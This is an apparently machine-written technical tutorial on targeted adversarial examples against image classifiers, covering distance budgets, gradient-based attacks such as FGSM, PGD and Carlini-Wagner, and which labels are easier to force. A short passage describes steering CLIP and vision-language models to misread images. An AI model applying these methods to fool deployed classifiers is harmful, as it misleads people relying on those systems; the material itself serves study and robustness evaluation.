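# Forcing a Classifier to Any Chosen Label: Targeted Adversarial Examples and How to Judge Them

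## What it means to force a chosen label

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning classifier mislabels it. The input is usually a photograph. An attacker changes the brightness of its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice, and a classifier that had labelled the picture "dog" now gives it a different label. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named these inputs in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, after finding them for every image-recognition network they studied. NIST (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces earlier adversarial examples, against simple spam filters, back to 2004.

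Some attackers accept any misclassification, while others choose a specific wrong label before altering the image. Researchers often write as if the second kind of attacker could force any label. That claim can mean several things, some much stronger than others, and we need a few definitions to tell them apart.

### From pixels to a label

A classifier is a function C that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed list of m labels. For a greyscale image, x is a list of numbers from 0 (black) to 1 (white), one per pixel. A colour image has three numbers per pixel.

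A neural network reaches its label by way of scores. For each label it computes a raw score, the logit, and a last step called softmax turns the logits z₁, …, zₘ into numbers that behave like probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ))

Each pᵢ lies between 0 and 1, and they add up to 1. The classifier outputs the label with the highest pᵢ. Suppose a toy road-sign classifier has three labels and, for a photograph of a stop sign, computes logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "yield". Softmax turns these into 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, so the output is "stop". Softmax preserves the order of the logits, so the label with the highest logit also has the highest pᵢ. To make this classifier output "yield", an attacker has to alter the photograph until the logit for "yield" is higher than the other two.

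### How much change is allowed

Without a limit on the change, the task is trivial. An attacker who may alter everything can swap the photograph of a dog for a photograph of an airplane, and a classifier that then outputs "airplane" has made no mistake. Hence the perturbation budget, usually written ε, which is the largest change the attacker may make. The distortion is the size of the change he actually makes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, set out the three measures of size in common use:

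- L0 counts the pixels that differ. In a colour image, Carlini and Wagner count a pixel once if any of its three values has changed.
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance: square the change in each value, add up the squares, take the root.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single value, however many values change.

The table shows three ways to alter a four-pixel greyscale image with the values 0.2, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8. The last column gives the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values.

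| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, +0.1, 0, −0.2 | 2 | 0.224 | 0.2 | 0.0125 |
| +0.1, +0.1, +0.1, +0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| +0.3, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.0225 |

A budget is meaningless without its measure, because the measure determines which changes the budget permits. Of the three changes, an L∞ budget of 0.1 permits only the uniform brightening, while an L0 budget of one pixel permits only the change of 0.3 to a single pixel, which is the largest of the three by every other measure.

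The size of a reported change also depends on the pixel scale. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) uses pixel values from 0 to 255, so its largest budget for photographed images, 16, is about 0.063 on a scale from 0 to 1. Image size matters too. In a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, shifting every pixel by 0.01 gives an L2 distance of 1, the same as turning a single pixel from black to white. A viewer might well notice the white dot but not the shift. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances perfectly measures what people perceive as similar. Researchers use them because they are precise, which makes it clear whether an attack stays within a given limit.

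### Any wrong label, or one in particular

Write y for the source label, the correct label of the input before anyone alters it, and t for the target label, the wrong label the attacker wants. Write D(x, x′) for the distance between the original x and the altered version x′. An untargeted attack succeeds if

C(x′) ≠ y and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

A targeted attack, with some t ≠ y fixed in advance, succeeds only if

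C(x′) = t and D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

*Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) covers targeted and untargeted attacks with a single condition, that the classifier's output must fall in a success set. The set contains only the target label t for a targeted attack, and every label except y for an untargeted one. Since t is one of the labels other than y, every targeted success is also an untargeted success.

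When there are more than two labels, an untargeted success need not be a targeted one. In the toy road-sign classifier, an attacker who wants "yield" might move the logits from 4, 2 and 1 to 3, 3.5 and 2.5. The classifier now wrongly outputs "speed limit", so the attempt is an untargeted success but a targeted failure, even though the logit for "yield" rose as much as the logit for "speed limit".

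The same relation holds for distortion, since the smallest change that causes any error is the smallest change that reaches the nearest wrong label. Carlini and Wagner describe an untargeted attack as a more efficient, often less accurate, way of running a targeted attack on each wrong label and keeping the closest result. It also follows that if no untargeted example exists within the distortion budget, no targeted one does either, but an image with no example for one target may still have one for another.

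The difference between a targeted and an untargeted attack depends on the number of labels. With two labels the attacks are the same, because there is only one wrong label. Malware detection is the standard example. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that defenders may care only about malicious programs that pass as benign, and not about benign programs flagged as malicious. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, usually has 1,000 labels, so each image has 999 possible targets, and an untargeted attacker can succeed with any one of them.

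Many of those 999 errors are of little interest. Kurakin and colleagues describe mistaking one breed of sled dog for another as uninteresting, in contrast to mistaking a dog for an airplane. ImageNet offers many opportunities for such uninteresting errors. *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) counts 123 domesticated animals among the 1,000 labels, and of 21,651 adversarial examples made from pictures of these animals, 83.5 per cent were given a label from the same group.

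An attacker's goal can depend on which wrong label the classifier gives. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a stop sign and got a road-sign classifier to label it "Speed Limit 45". If a car mistook the stop sign for a yield sign instead, it might still slow down. The stickers pass for graffiti but are plainly visible, so this example doesn't show how small a change can be. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers have a financial motive to confuse cars, so face recognition may be a better example. NIST describes printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer either evade a face-recognition system or pass for another individual. Evasion is enough to get past a watchlist, but getting into another person's account requires being recognized as that person.

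Papers differ on which label the classifier's new output must differ from for an attack to count as a success. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) lists three possibilities: the classifier's own output on the original, the correct label of the altered input, and the correct label of the original. *SoK* (2023), a survey of attacks on models whose internals the attacker cannot see, notes the same variety. The three labels are the same if the classifier was right about the original and the change is too small to alter what the picture shows. Both conditions usually hold for accurate classifiers and small budgets.

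Carlini and Wagner point out that if a classifier is right 80 per cent of the time, one image in five counts as an untargeted success without being changed at all. Far fewer unchanged images count as targeted successes, because the classifier's existing error has to match the attacker's chosen label. Only some papers exclude images that the classifier already gets wrong. Terminology also varies. *SDM* (2026), a paper on measuring robustness, uses the unqualified term "adversarial example" only for the untargeted kind. A high success rate for "adversarial examples" may therefore measure only untargeted attacks.

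### Four readings of "any label"

Carlini and Wagner claim in their abstract that, for an input and "any target classification", it is possible to find a similar input that the network classifies that way. When they define the targeted adversarial example in the body of the paper, crediting the discovery to Szegedy and colleagues, they write that this is "often" possible. A classifier with some unreachable labels would contradict the first claim but not the second. In NIST's definition, the attacker can change the classification to any class they choose, and "often" qualifies only how small the change is. Szegedy and colleagues had written in 2013 that one can "arbitrarily change" a network's prediction, which could mean changing it to any chosen label or merely to a different one.

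Forcing a classifier to a chosen label can mean at least four different things. In each, "close" means within a limit at which a person would still give the picture its source label.

1. Some label: for most inputs x, there is at least one wrong label t and a close x′ with C(x′) = t.
2. A random label: draw an input x, then draw t at random from its m − 1 wrong labels. Usually there is a close x′ with C(x′) = t.
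3. Every label: for every input x and every wrong label t, there is a close x′ with C(x′) = t. The distance needed may differ from one pair of x and t to the next.
4. Every label within one budget: there is a single small ε, fixed before anyone has seen x or t, such that for every x and every t some x′ within ε of x has C(x′) = t.

The "some label" claim means the same thing as untargeted success. Any untargeted attack that works on most images supports it, and so does a targeted attack that reaches one convenient label per image. Szegedy and colleagues instead show a varied set of pictures that a network labels "ostrich" after small changes. This is good evidence that many inputs can be forced to one particular label, but it doesn't show whether each picture can be forced to each of the other 998 wrong labels.

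Testing the "random label" claim requires targets that nobody picked for convenience and a targeted success rate, which is the share of attempts in which the classifier gives the target label. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues define three related quantities. The first is the targeted risk for one source label and one target label, which is the probability that an input with that source label has a close version with that target label. The second is the average of this risk over all sources for a fixed target, and the ostrich pictures are evidence about this average. The third is the average over all pairs of source and target, which a random draw estimates.

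An attack can have a high average success rate over pairs of images and target labels even if it always fails on some pairs. Suppose it reaches a randomly chosen target 95 per cent of the time on a classifier with 1,000 labels. It might reach every label 19 times out of 20, or it might never reach about 50 of the labels from any image and always reach the rest. Only an average of exactly 100 per cent would rule out pairs on which the attack always fails, and a finite sample of random targets cannot establish that.

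Supporting a claim about "every label" requires targeting every wrong label for each image and looking at the hardest one. This takes nine attacks per image with ten labels and 999 with 1,000 labels. In the 1,000-label case, Carlini and Wagner attack only a sample of 100 targets, so their hardest target is only the hardest in that sample. Even a complete test would cover only the images in it. Extending the result to all inputs requires either a mathematical argument or the assumption that other inputs behave the same way.

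Refuting the claim is no easier. If an attack finds a suitable x′, it shows that the chosen label can be forced for that image, but if it finds none, the search may have been poor. Carlini and Wagner make the corresponding point about defences, that attacks can give only an upper bound on a network's robustness and a lower bound requires a proof.

The single-budget claim requires the same exhaustive test, with ε set beforehand. Carlini and colleagues describe two common measures of robustness: the classifier's worst performance within a fixed budget, and the average or median of the smallest distortion that works on each input. Such an average cannot support a claim about one budget. If eight of an image's nine wrong labels need a distortion of 1 and the ninth needs 10, the average is 2, but an attacker with a budget of 2 cannot get the ninth label.

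## How an attack steers a classifier to one label

To force a target label, an attacker needs to know which changes to the image raise the target's logit and which lower the logits of its rivals. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can find these changes by computing the gradients of the logits. A logit's gradient lists, for each pixel value, how fast the logit rises as that value rises. Random changes are much less effective. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until they were hardly readable, and the network still labelled about half of them correctly. Changes found by optimization were about a sixteenth of that size, and the network mislabelled every digit.

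### Replacing the constraint with a penalty

For an image x and a target label t, Szegedy and colleagues look for the smallest change r that does the job:

minimize ‖r‖₂ subject to C(x + r) = t, with every value of x + r between 0 and 1.

Here ‖r‖₂ is the L2 size of the change, and the limits of 0 and 1 (the "box constraint") keep the result a valid image. The difficult part is the condition C(x + r) = t. A classifier's output stays the same until the image crosses a boundary and then switches at once, so the output gives no hint of which way the boundary lies. They therefore replace the condition with a penalty that varies smoothly:

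minimize c·‖r‖ + loss(x + r, t), with the same limits on x + r.

The usual loss is the cross-entropy, −log pₜ, which is near 0 when the classifier is almost sure of the target and grows as pₜ falls. The constant c sets how much a small change matters relative to a low loss. Szegedy and colleagues minimized the sum with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimizer, and repeated the search with different values of c to find a close image that the network gave the target label. That image may not be the closest one, because a neural network's loss isn't convex (bowl-shaped), so the search can settle in a dip that isn't the lowest. If the loss were convex, the method would solve the original problem exactly.

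### What the gradient does to each logit

The loss falls as log pₜ rises, so the attacker follows the gradient of log pₜ. From the softmax formula,

log pₜ = zₜ − log(exp(z₁) + … + exp(zₘ)).

A small increase in zₜ raises log pₜ by 1 − pₜ times that increase, while a small increase in a rival's logit zᵢ lowers it by pᵢ times as much. Writing ∇ for the gradient with respect to the pixel values, the chain rule gives

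∇log pₜ = (1 − pₜ)∇zₜ − Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ,

where the sum runs over every label i other than t. The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − pₜ is the total probability of the rivals, and we can rewrite the formula as

∇log pₜ = Σ pᵢ(∇zₜ − ∇zᵢ).

Each bracket is the direction that raises the target's logit relative to one rival, and its weight is the probability the classifier currently gives that rival. In the toy road-sign classifier, an attacker aiming for "yield" follows the sum of the logit gradients with weights of +0.958 for "yield", −0.844 for "stop" and −0.114 for "speed limit", so most of the downward push falls on "stop", the classifier's current top label.

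An untargeted attack lowers log p for the source label instead. Its weights in the same example are −0.156 on "stop", +0.114 on "speed limit" and +0.042 on "yield". Most of the upward push goes to the most likely wrong label, so untargeted attacks tend to end at a nearby label.

### One large step or many small ones

L-BFGS was slow. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) notes that its cost had made it impractical to train networks on adversarial examples, and introduces a method that computes the gradient only once:

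x′ = x − ε·sign(∇loss(x, t)).

The attack moves every pixel value by the full budget ε, up or down according to the sign of its gradient. If the loss were linear in the pixels, this would be the best possible change under an L∞ budget, because each value would contribute independently and would contribute most when moved by the full ε.

Kurakin and colleagues take several smaller steps of size α and compute a new gradient before each one:

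xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ − α·sign(∇loss(xₖ, t))).

The clip operation projects the image back into the budget by moving any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. It also moves any value outside the range from 0 to 1 back inside it. Researchers call the repeated step and clip the basic iterative method or, in a closely related form, projected gradient descent (PGD). Some versions start from a random point within the budget, as *ATAC* (2025) describes for attacks on image-text models. A typical setting, used in *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection for Robust and Efficient Vision Transformers* (2026), is ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Four steps are enough to reach the edge of the budget, and the other six allow pixels to reverse direction.

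Carlini and Wagner compared the single-step and iterated attacks on Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. The single-step attack always produced a wrong label, but it reached a randomly chosen target label for only 2 per cent of images. The iterated attack reached the target for 99 per cent. The single-step attack reached random targets 42 per cent of the time on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 51 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs with ten labels. The iterated attack scored 100 per cent on both. Carlini and Wagner tried a range of ε for each image and counted the attack as successful if any value worked, so too small an ε cannot explain the single-step attack's failures.

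One reason is that the target has to beat every rival, but the gradient at the original image gives almost no weight to rivals that are unlikely there, even if the step is about to make one of them likely. Suppose that two pixel values change by a and b, and that the toy classifier's logits are

stop = 4 − 5a − 2b, speed limit = 2 + 5a + 10b, yield = 1 + 10a.

Raising b lowers the score for "stop" a little and raises the score for "speed limit" a lot. Because "speed limit" is unlikely at the start, the gradient of log p for "yield" with respect to b is slightly positive (about 0.55), and the sign method raises both pixels by ε. Once ε exceeds 0.091, the classifier no longer outputs "stop". But "speed limit" then leads "yield" by 1 + 5ε, so no single step of any size produces "yield". The table compares one step of 0.25 with five steps of 0.05 within the same budget.

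| | a | b | stop | speed limit | yield | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 | 1 | stop |
| Single step of 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.75 | 3.5 | speed limit |
| Small step 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 3.65 | 2.75 | 1.5 | stop |
| Small step 2 | 0.10 | 0 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 2 | stop |
| Small step 3 | 0.15 | −0.05 | 3.35 | 2.25 | 2.5 | stop |
| Small step 4 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 3.2 | 2 | 3 | stop |
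| Small step 5 | 0.25 | −0.15 | 3.05 | 1.75 | 3.5 | yield |

After the first small step, "speed limit" is likely enough to reverse the gradient for pixel b, so the attack lowers b from then on.

The logits of a real network, unlike those in this example, are not exactly linear, so a gradient also goes out of date as the image moves. *JMA* (Tondi, Guo and colleagues, 2024) shows this effect separately from that of overlooked rivals. Its attack treats the logits as linear near the image and solves for the smallest change that puts the target ahead of every rival at once. If the logits were truly linear, one solution would suffice. In practice, the attack often has to move the image part of the way and compute the gradients again. In a test on a network with 2,000 labels, this took an average of about 7 to 22 rounds, depending on the step size.

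### Carlini and Wagner's objective

Carlini and Wagner keep the penalty form but change the loss. They write Z(x′)ᵢ for the logit of label i on the altered image x′ = x + δ, and their L2 attack solves

minimize ‖δ‖₂² + c·f(x′), where f(x′) = max( max over i ≠ t of Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

The inner maximum is the highest logit among the labels other than the target. Subtracting the target's logit gives the gap that the attack still has to close, which is positive as long as another label has a higher logit than the target. At each step, the gap depends on only one of the other labels, though which one can change during the attack. The gradient of log pₜ, by contrast, includes all of them, weighted by their probabilities.

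The outer maximum stops f from falling below −κ. With κ = 0, f reaches its minimum as soon as the target's score ties with the highest other score. After that, the optimizer can only improve the distance term, so it shrinks the change and the result stays close to the boundary. With a larger κ, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ. In the last row of the table the target leads by 0.45, so f is already at its minimum if κ = 0, but with κ = 2 the attack would widen the lead by another 1.55. Carlini and Wagner use κ = 0 for their main attacks, and a higher κ when they want adversarial examples that also fool other models.

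The constant c multiplies the loss here, whereas in Szegedy and colleagues' version it multiplies the distance. If c is too small, leaving the image unchanged minimises the objective. If c is too large, the first steps move towards the target by the fastest route, and the final change is larger than necessary. On MNIST the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always worked but the distortion grew. Carlini and Wagner therefore look for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with 10,000 steps of gradient descent in each. The resulting distortion was within 5 per cent of the best they found at any c in 70 per cent of cases, and within 30 per cent in 98 per cent.

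The attack keeps pixel values between 0 and 1 by optimizing a new variable w and setting x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1), which lies in that range for any w. Variants of the attack use the other distance measures. The L∞ version penalizes every change above a threshold and keeps lowering the threshold, because penalizing only the largest change makes the optimizer alternate between pixels. The L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time resetting the pixel that contributed least and keeping it fixed at its original value.

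Later papers often run this attack with far less computation. *Foveation-Guided Dynamic Token Selection* fixes c at 1 instead of searching for it, and takes 50 steps. Reducing the computation can greatly lower the success rate. When Tondi and colleagues ran Carlini and Wagner's attack on a traffic-sign classifier with random targets, it succeeded 19 per cent of the time with 5 rounds of search and at most 100 steps in each, starting from c = 0.0001. With 10 rounds, up to 5,000 steps and a starting value of 0.1, it succeeded 82 per cent of the time. Both runs attacked the same classifier, so most of the failures in the shorter run happened because the search missed adversarial examples that existed.

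### How much the loss matters

Carlini and Wagner tested seven candidate losses before choosing one, and report that the quality of the adversarial examples differed by a factor of three between the best loss and the worst. The table shows results for four of the seven, with random targets on MNIST and the tanh method.

| Loss | Targeted success rate | Mean L2 distortion of successes |
|---|---|---|
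| Highest rival logit minus target logit | 100% | 3.47 |
| Cross-entropy, −log pₜ | 100% | 4.35 |
| Highest rival probability minus target probability | 44% | 3.22 |
| 0.5 minus target probability | 55% | 4.03 |

The first and third losses have the same form, except that one uses logits and the other uses the probabilities that softmax makes from them. That alone cuts the success rate from 100 to 44 per cent. (The lower distortion in the third row is no advantage, because the average leaves out the images on which the attack failed, and these were probably the harder ones.)

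Losses based on probabilities are hard to optimize with a single value of c because softmax flattens out at the extremes. The slope of pₜ with respect to zₜ is pₜ(1 − pₜ), which is almost 0 when the classifier is nearly certain that the target is wrong. The optimizer then moves only if c is enormous, and Carlini and Wagner found that c averaged about a million for the loss in the last row. Once pₜ starts to rise, the slope grows quickly, and the same c makes the loss far outweigh the distance term. The target's logit instead rises almost linearly along a straight line from the original image to the adversarial one, so a single value of c can work for the whole path.

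They give the same explanation for cross-entropy, which they call the worst of the seven. The explanation doesn't fit well, because the logarithm undoes the flattening. The slope of log pₜ with respect to zₜ is 1 − pₜ, as derived above, which is close to 1 at the start. The ranking doesn't fit well either, since cross-entropy always succeeded in their own results, with distortions only about 1.2 to 1.3 times those of the best loss. A factor of three does appear for the loss in the last row, when the attack targets whichever wrong label is easiest and keeps pixels in range by a different method. The results are good evidence for using logits instead of raw probabilities, but much weaker evidence against cross-entropy, which many later attacks still use.

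### Every pair of digits, and blank images

Carlini and Wagner tested this attack on every label, as a claim about every label requires. They turned the first MNIST image of each digit into each of the other nine digits, for 90 source-target pairs under each of the three distance measures. All the attacks reached their targets. With the L2 attack, almost every result looked the same as the original. Turning a 7 into a 6 was one of the few exceptions, and it was also the worst case for the other two measures. The L0 changes were generally visible.

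Ten starting images is a small sample, but the same attacks also reached all nine wrong labels for each of the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and of CIFAR-10. Both counts include successes regardless of how much the image was changed, so they are relevant to the claim that every label can be reached at some distance, but not to the claim about a single small budget.

Carlini and Wagner also got the network to label an all-black image and an all-white image as each digit, again for all three measures. The network already labelled the black image "1" and the white image "8", so those two cases needed no change. An earlier attack had done this under the L0 measure, but for the targets 0, 2, 3 and 5 it had in effect drawn a recognizable digit. In Carlini and Wagner's images no digit is recognizable. A blank image has no correct digit label, so these are not adversarial examples in the strict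 sense. But they rule out one explanation of the results on digit pairs, that the attack needs existing strokes to reshape into the target digit.

For ImageNet, they claim that flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel can change an image's label to any other. Such a flip changes a value by 1/255, or about 0.004. But their own average L∞ distortion for a random target is 0.006, so a typical target needs a larger change, though still a very small one.

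### Vision transformers and image-text encoders

These experiments used convolutional networks, which apply small filters across the image. Many current classifiers are vision transformers, which cut the image into patches and compute how each patch relates to the others. The derivation above also applies to transformers, because an attack needs only logits and their gradients, which transformers have.

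Moving an image away from its source label is still easy. *Empirical evaluation of the Frank-Wolfe methods for constructing white-box adversarial attacks* (2025) reports that one untargeted sign step with a budget of 8/255 reduced the test accuracy of a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10 to 22.58 per cent.

The most direct evidence that an attack can reach a chosen label is Tondi and colleagues' test with 2,000 labels on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer. They took 200 images that the network classified correctly, drew a random target label for each, and reached it in 99 to 100 per cent of cases. Pixel values typically changed by less than two of the 255 brightness steps. They used their own solver rather than the sign method or Carlini and Wagner's attack, so the result shows that gradients still lead to the target on this network, but not how well the older algorithms would do.

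They also attacked classifiers that decide separately whether each of 20 kinds of object is present. The target was the full set of 20 answers with ten reversed at random, and an attempt failed if even one answer didn't match. With suitable settings, the attack produced the exact target for every image they tried, on both ViT-B/16 and a classifier built on CLIP, an image-text model. An adaptation of Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded at most 74 per cent of the time on ViT-B/16.

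CLIP can also classify images without an added classifier. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Spectral Rectification*, describe how. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers v, called an embedding, and another turns a phrase such as "a photo of a dog" into an embedding uᵢ for each candidate label. The similarity between v and uᵢ, multiplied by a constant τ, serves as the logit for label i. The earlier formula then becomes, with respect to v,

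∇log pₜ = τ(uₜ − Σ pᵢuᵢ),

where the sum now includes the target itself. A targeted attack moves the image's embedding towards the target phrase and away from the average of all the candidate phrases, weighted by their current probabilities. The attacker can put any phrase on the list, so the possible targets are no longer fixed when the model is trained.

Nie and colleagues use this targeted cross-entropy attack, with a budget of 4/255 and 50 steps, to test a defence for CLIP. They also use a loss that divides the gap between the source and target logits by the spread among the highest logits, so rescaling the logits does not change it. In their tests, untargeted attacks reduced the average accuracy of one undefended version of CLIP across 16 datasets from 69.8 to 1.7 per cent.

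Models that answer in free text have no list of labels, so the target is a description. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) paired images at random and tried to make models respond to one image as if it were the other. The attack succeeded more than 45 per cent of the time on Granite-Vision-3.2-2B at larger budgets, but only about 2 per cent of the time on Phi-3.5-Vision. Phi-3.5-Vision may be hard to steer, or the search may have been too weak, as with the hurried runs on traffic signs.

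## Why some labels are easier to reach than others

Even an attack that can force every label has to change the image far more for some labels than for others, partly because some labels start with lower logits. The difficulty also depends on how fast the attacker can raise the target's logit and on which other logits rise with it. These effects are easy to calculate for a classifier with linear logits and two input values.

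### A worked example with three labels

Write z(i) for the logit of label i. The input is a pair of numbers (x₁, x₂) that starts at (0, 0), and the logits are

z(y) = 4, z(a) = 3 + x₁, z(b) = 0.8x₁ + 0.6x₂.

The classifier correctly outputs y, whose logit of 4 exceeds the 3 for a and the 0 for b. Unlike pixel values, x₁ and x₂ can take any value. We measure the change by its L2 distance.

Label a is easy to reach. It trails y by 1 and gains 1 for every unit of x₁, so it catches up at (1, 0), a distance of 1 from the start. (At that exact point the two labels tie, and the smallest further step makes a win.)

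The logit for label b starts 4 below the logit for y. It rises fastest in the direction (0.8, 0.6), by 1 per unit of distance, so it ties with y at (3.2, 2.4), a distance of 4. But the classifier outputs label a there, because the same move raises the logit for a to 6.2. An attacker could first aim for a tie between b and a. The nearest one is at (−1.5, 4.5), a distance of 4.74, but both logits are only 1.5 there and the output is still y.

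Neither point works, so the nearest point that does must be where b ties with both rivals. The logit for a equals 4 when x₁ = 1, and then 0.8 + 0.6x₂ = 4 gives x₂ = 5.33. The distance is √(1² + 5.33²) = 5.43.

| Point | Distance | z(y) | z(a) | z(b) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 4 | 3 | 0 | y |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.8 | y and a tie |
| (3.2, 2.4) | 4 | 4 | 6.2 | 4 | a |
| (−1.5, 4.5) | 4.74 | 4 | 1.5 | 1.5 | y |
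| (1, 5.33) | 5.43 | 4 | 4 | 4 | all three tie |

A targeted attack has to raise the target's score above every other label's, so comparing the target with the source label alone can underestimate the change needed. Here, comparing b only with y gives a distance of 4, about a quarter below the true value. An attacker with a budget of 5 can force a but not b, even though that budget is enough to raise b above y. With 1,000 labels, the target must outscore 999 others, and any label besides the source can still score higher after the smallest change that raises the target above the source.

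The example also shows why a low starting score doesn't settle the matter. When logits are linear, target t catches the source label at a distance of

(z(y) − z(t)) / ‖∇z(t) − ∇z(y)‖₂,

which is the initial gap divided by the fastest rate at which the attacker can close it. Suppose the logit for b rose ten times as fast, so that z(b) = 8x₁ + 6x₂. It would still start at 0, the lowest of the three, but it would catch y at (0.32, 0.24), a distance of only 0.4. The logit for a is 3.32 there, so a is no obstacle. The label with the lowest score is now the easiest to reach.

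### Rules for choosing the target

The measured difficulty of targeted attacks depends on which targets the experimenter picks. Three common rules need only the classifier's scores for the original image, or nothing at all:

- Runner-up: take the wrong label with the highest score.
- Random: draw one of the wrong labels, each with the same probability.
- Least likely: take the label with the lowest score. Kurakin and colleagues, who wanted to avoid confusions between similar breeds of dog, used this rule.

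Carlini and Wagner run the attack on every wrong label and report the easiest target, which needed the least change (their "best case"), and the hardest, which needed the most (their "worst case"). Their "average case" is a random target.

The runner-up and least likely labels are only guesses at the easiest and hardest targets. Both guesses are right in the original example, where a is the runner-up and the easiest target, but wrong when b's logit rises ten times as fast. Guessing is still useful because it takes only one attack per image. Some papers blur the difference between the runner-up and the easiest target. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) also found the least likely label the hardest of three choices for an attacker without access to the model, but it calls the runner-up the "easiest" label by definition.

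### How much the target matters

The table shows the mean distortion for Carlini and Wagner's three attacks, which all reached the target every time. The tests used 1,000 images from each dataset, and Inception v3 had labelled all the ImageNet images correctly.

| Dataset and measure | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
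| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 (untargeted) | 0.96 | 2.22 (least likely) |
| MNIST, L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
| CIFAR-10, L0 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 48 (untargeted) | 410 | 5,200 (least likely) |
| MNIST, L∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 (untargeted) | 0.006 | 0.01 (least likely) |

On CIFAR-10, the hardest target took three times as much L2 distortion as the easiest. That ratio is probably a little high, because the classifier already got a fifth of the images wrong, and these would add zeros to the average for the easiest target. Excluding them raises that average from 0.17 to about 0.21 and lowers the ratio to about 2.4. The correction makes little difference on MNIST, where the classifier was 99.5 per cent accurate.

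On ImageNet, forcing the least likely label took about seven times as much L2 distortion as an untargeted attack, but the change was still small. The L2 distance was 2.22. Spread evenly over an Inception v3 input, which has 299 by 299 pixels with three values each, that distance changes each value by about 0.0043, or roughly one of the 255 brightness steps.

Carlini and Wagner are inconsistent about what the ImageNet columns contain. They write that the extremes come from the sample of 100 targets, but they label the columns in their table "Untargeted" and "Least Likely". Either way, the true spread between the easiest and hardest of the 999 wrong labels is probably at least as wide as the table suggests, because neither the least likely label nor the hardest in a sample can be harder to reach than the hardest of all 999.

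The spread is widest when we count how many pixels an attack changes. Reaching the least likely ImageNet label meant changing 5,200 of the 89,401 pixels, over a hundred times as many as in the untargeted attack. This is probably because each pixel's value must stay between 0 and 1, so once the attack has used the most influential pixels, it has to change others that contribute less and less.

For weaker attacks, the choice of target can decide whether the attack works. On ImageNet, the single-step sign attack reached few random targets and did even worse on the hardest ones, but it did much better when any wrong label counted as success. The iterated version did hardly any worse on harder targets.

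| Targeted success rate | Easiest | Random | Hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, single step | 100% | 42% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, single step | 99% | 51% | 1% |
| ImageNet, single step | 100% (untargeted) | 2% | 0% (least likely) |
| MNIST, iterated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, iterated | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| ImageNet, iterated | 100% (untargeted) | 99% | 98% (least likely) |

Picking the best and worst of nine attempts creates a large spread even when every label is equally hard to reach, so the CIFAR-10 row for the single-step attack does not prove that some labels are far harder than others. Suppose the attack reached each label 51 per cent of the time, independently of the others. It would then reach at least one of the nine wrong labels for 99.8 per cent of images and all nine for 0.2 per cent, which is close to the 99 and 1 per cent in the table.

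The distortions similarly show that, for a given image, some labels are much farther away than others, but they don't show that the same labels are far away for every image. They also depend on the attack as well as the classifier. On ImageNet, the iterated sign attack matched Carlini and Wagner's L∞ attack for untargeted examples, at 0.004, but it needed 0.03 to reach the least likely label, three times as much as their attack needed. Part of that label's apparent difficulty therefore came from the attack.

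Average distortion can make harder targets look easier to reach if it leaves out failed attacks. When Carlini and Wagner's loss compared probabilities instead of logits, success on MNIST fell from 80 per cent on the easiest targets to 18 per cent on the hardest. The mean L2 distortion of the successful attacks also fell, from 4.55 to 2.93, although harder targets need larger changes.

### Labels that attract perturbations

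Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found in *Universal adversarial perturbations* that a single change can push many different images to the same label, as we might expect if some labels are easy to reach from many images. A universal perturbation is one fixed change that, when added to most images, makes a classifier mislabel them. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one by one. Whenever the current perturbation fails to change an image's label, the algorithm finds the smallest additional change that moves the image across a decision boundary, adds it to the perturbation, and shrinks the total if it exceeds the size limit.

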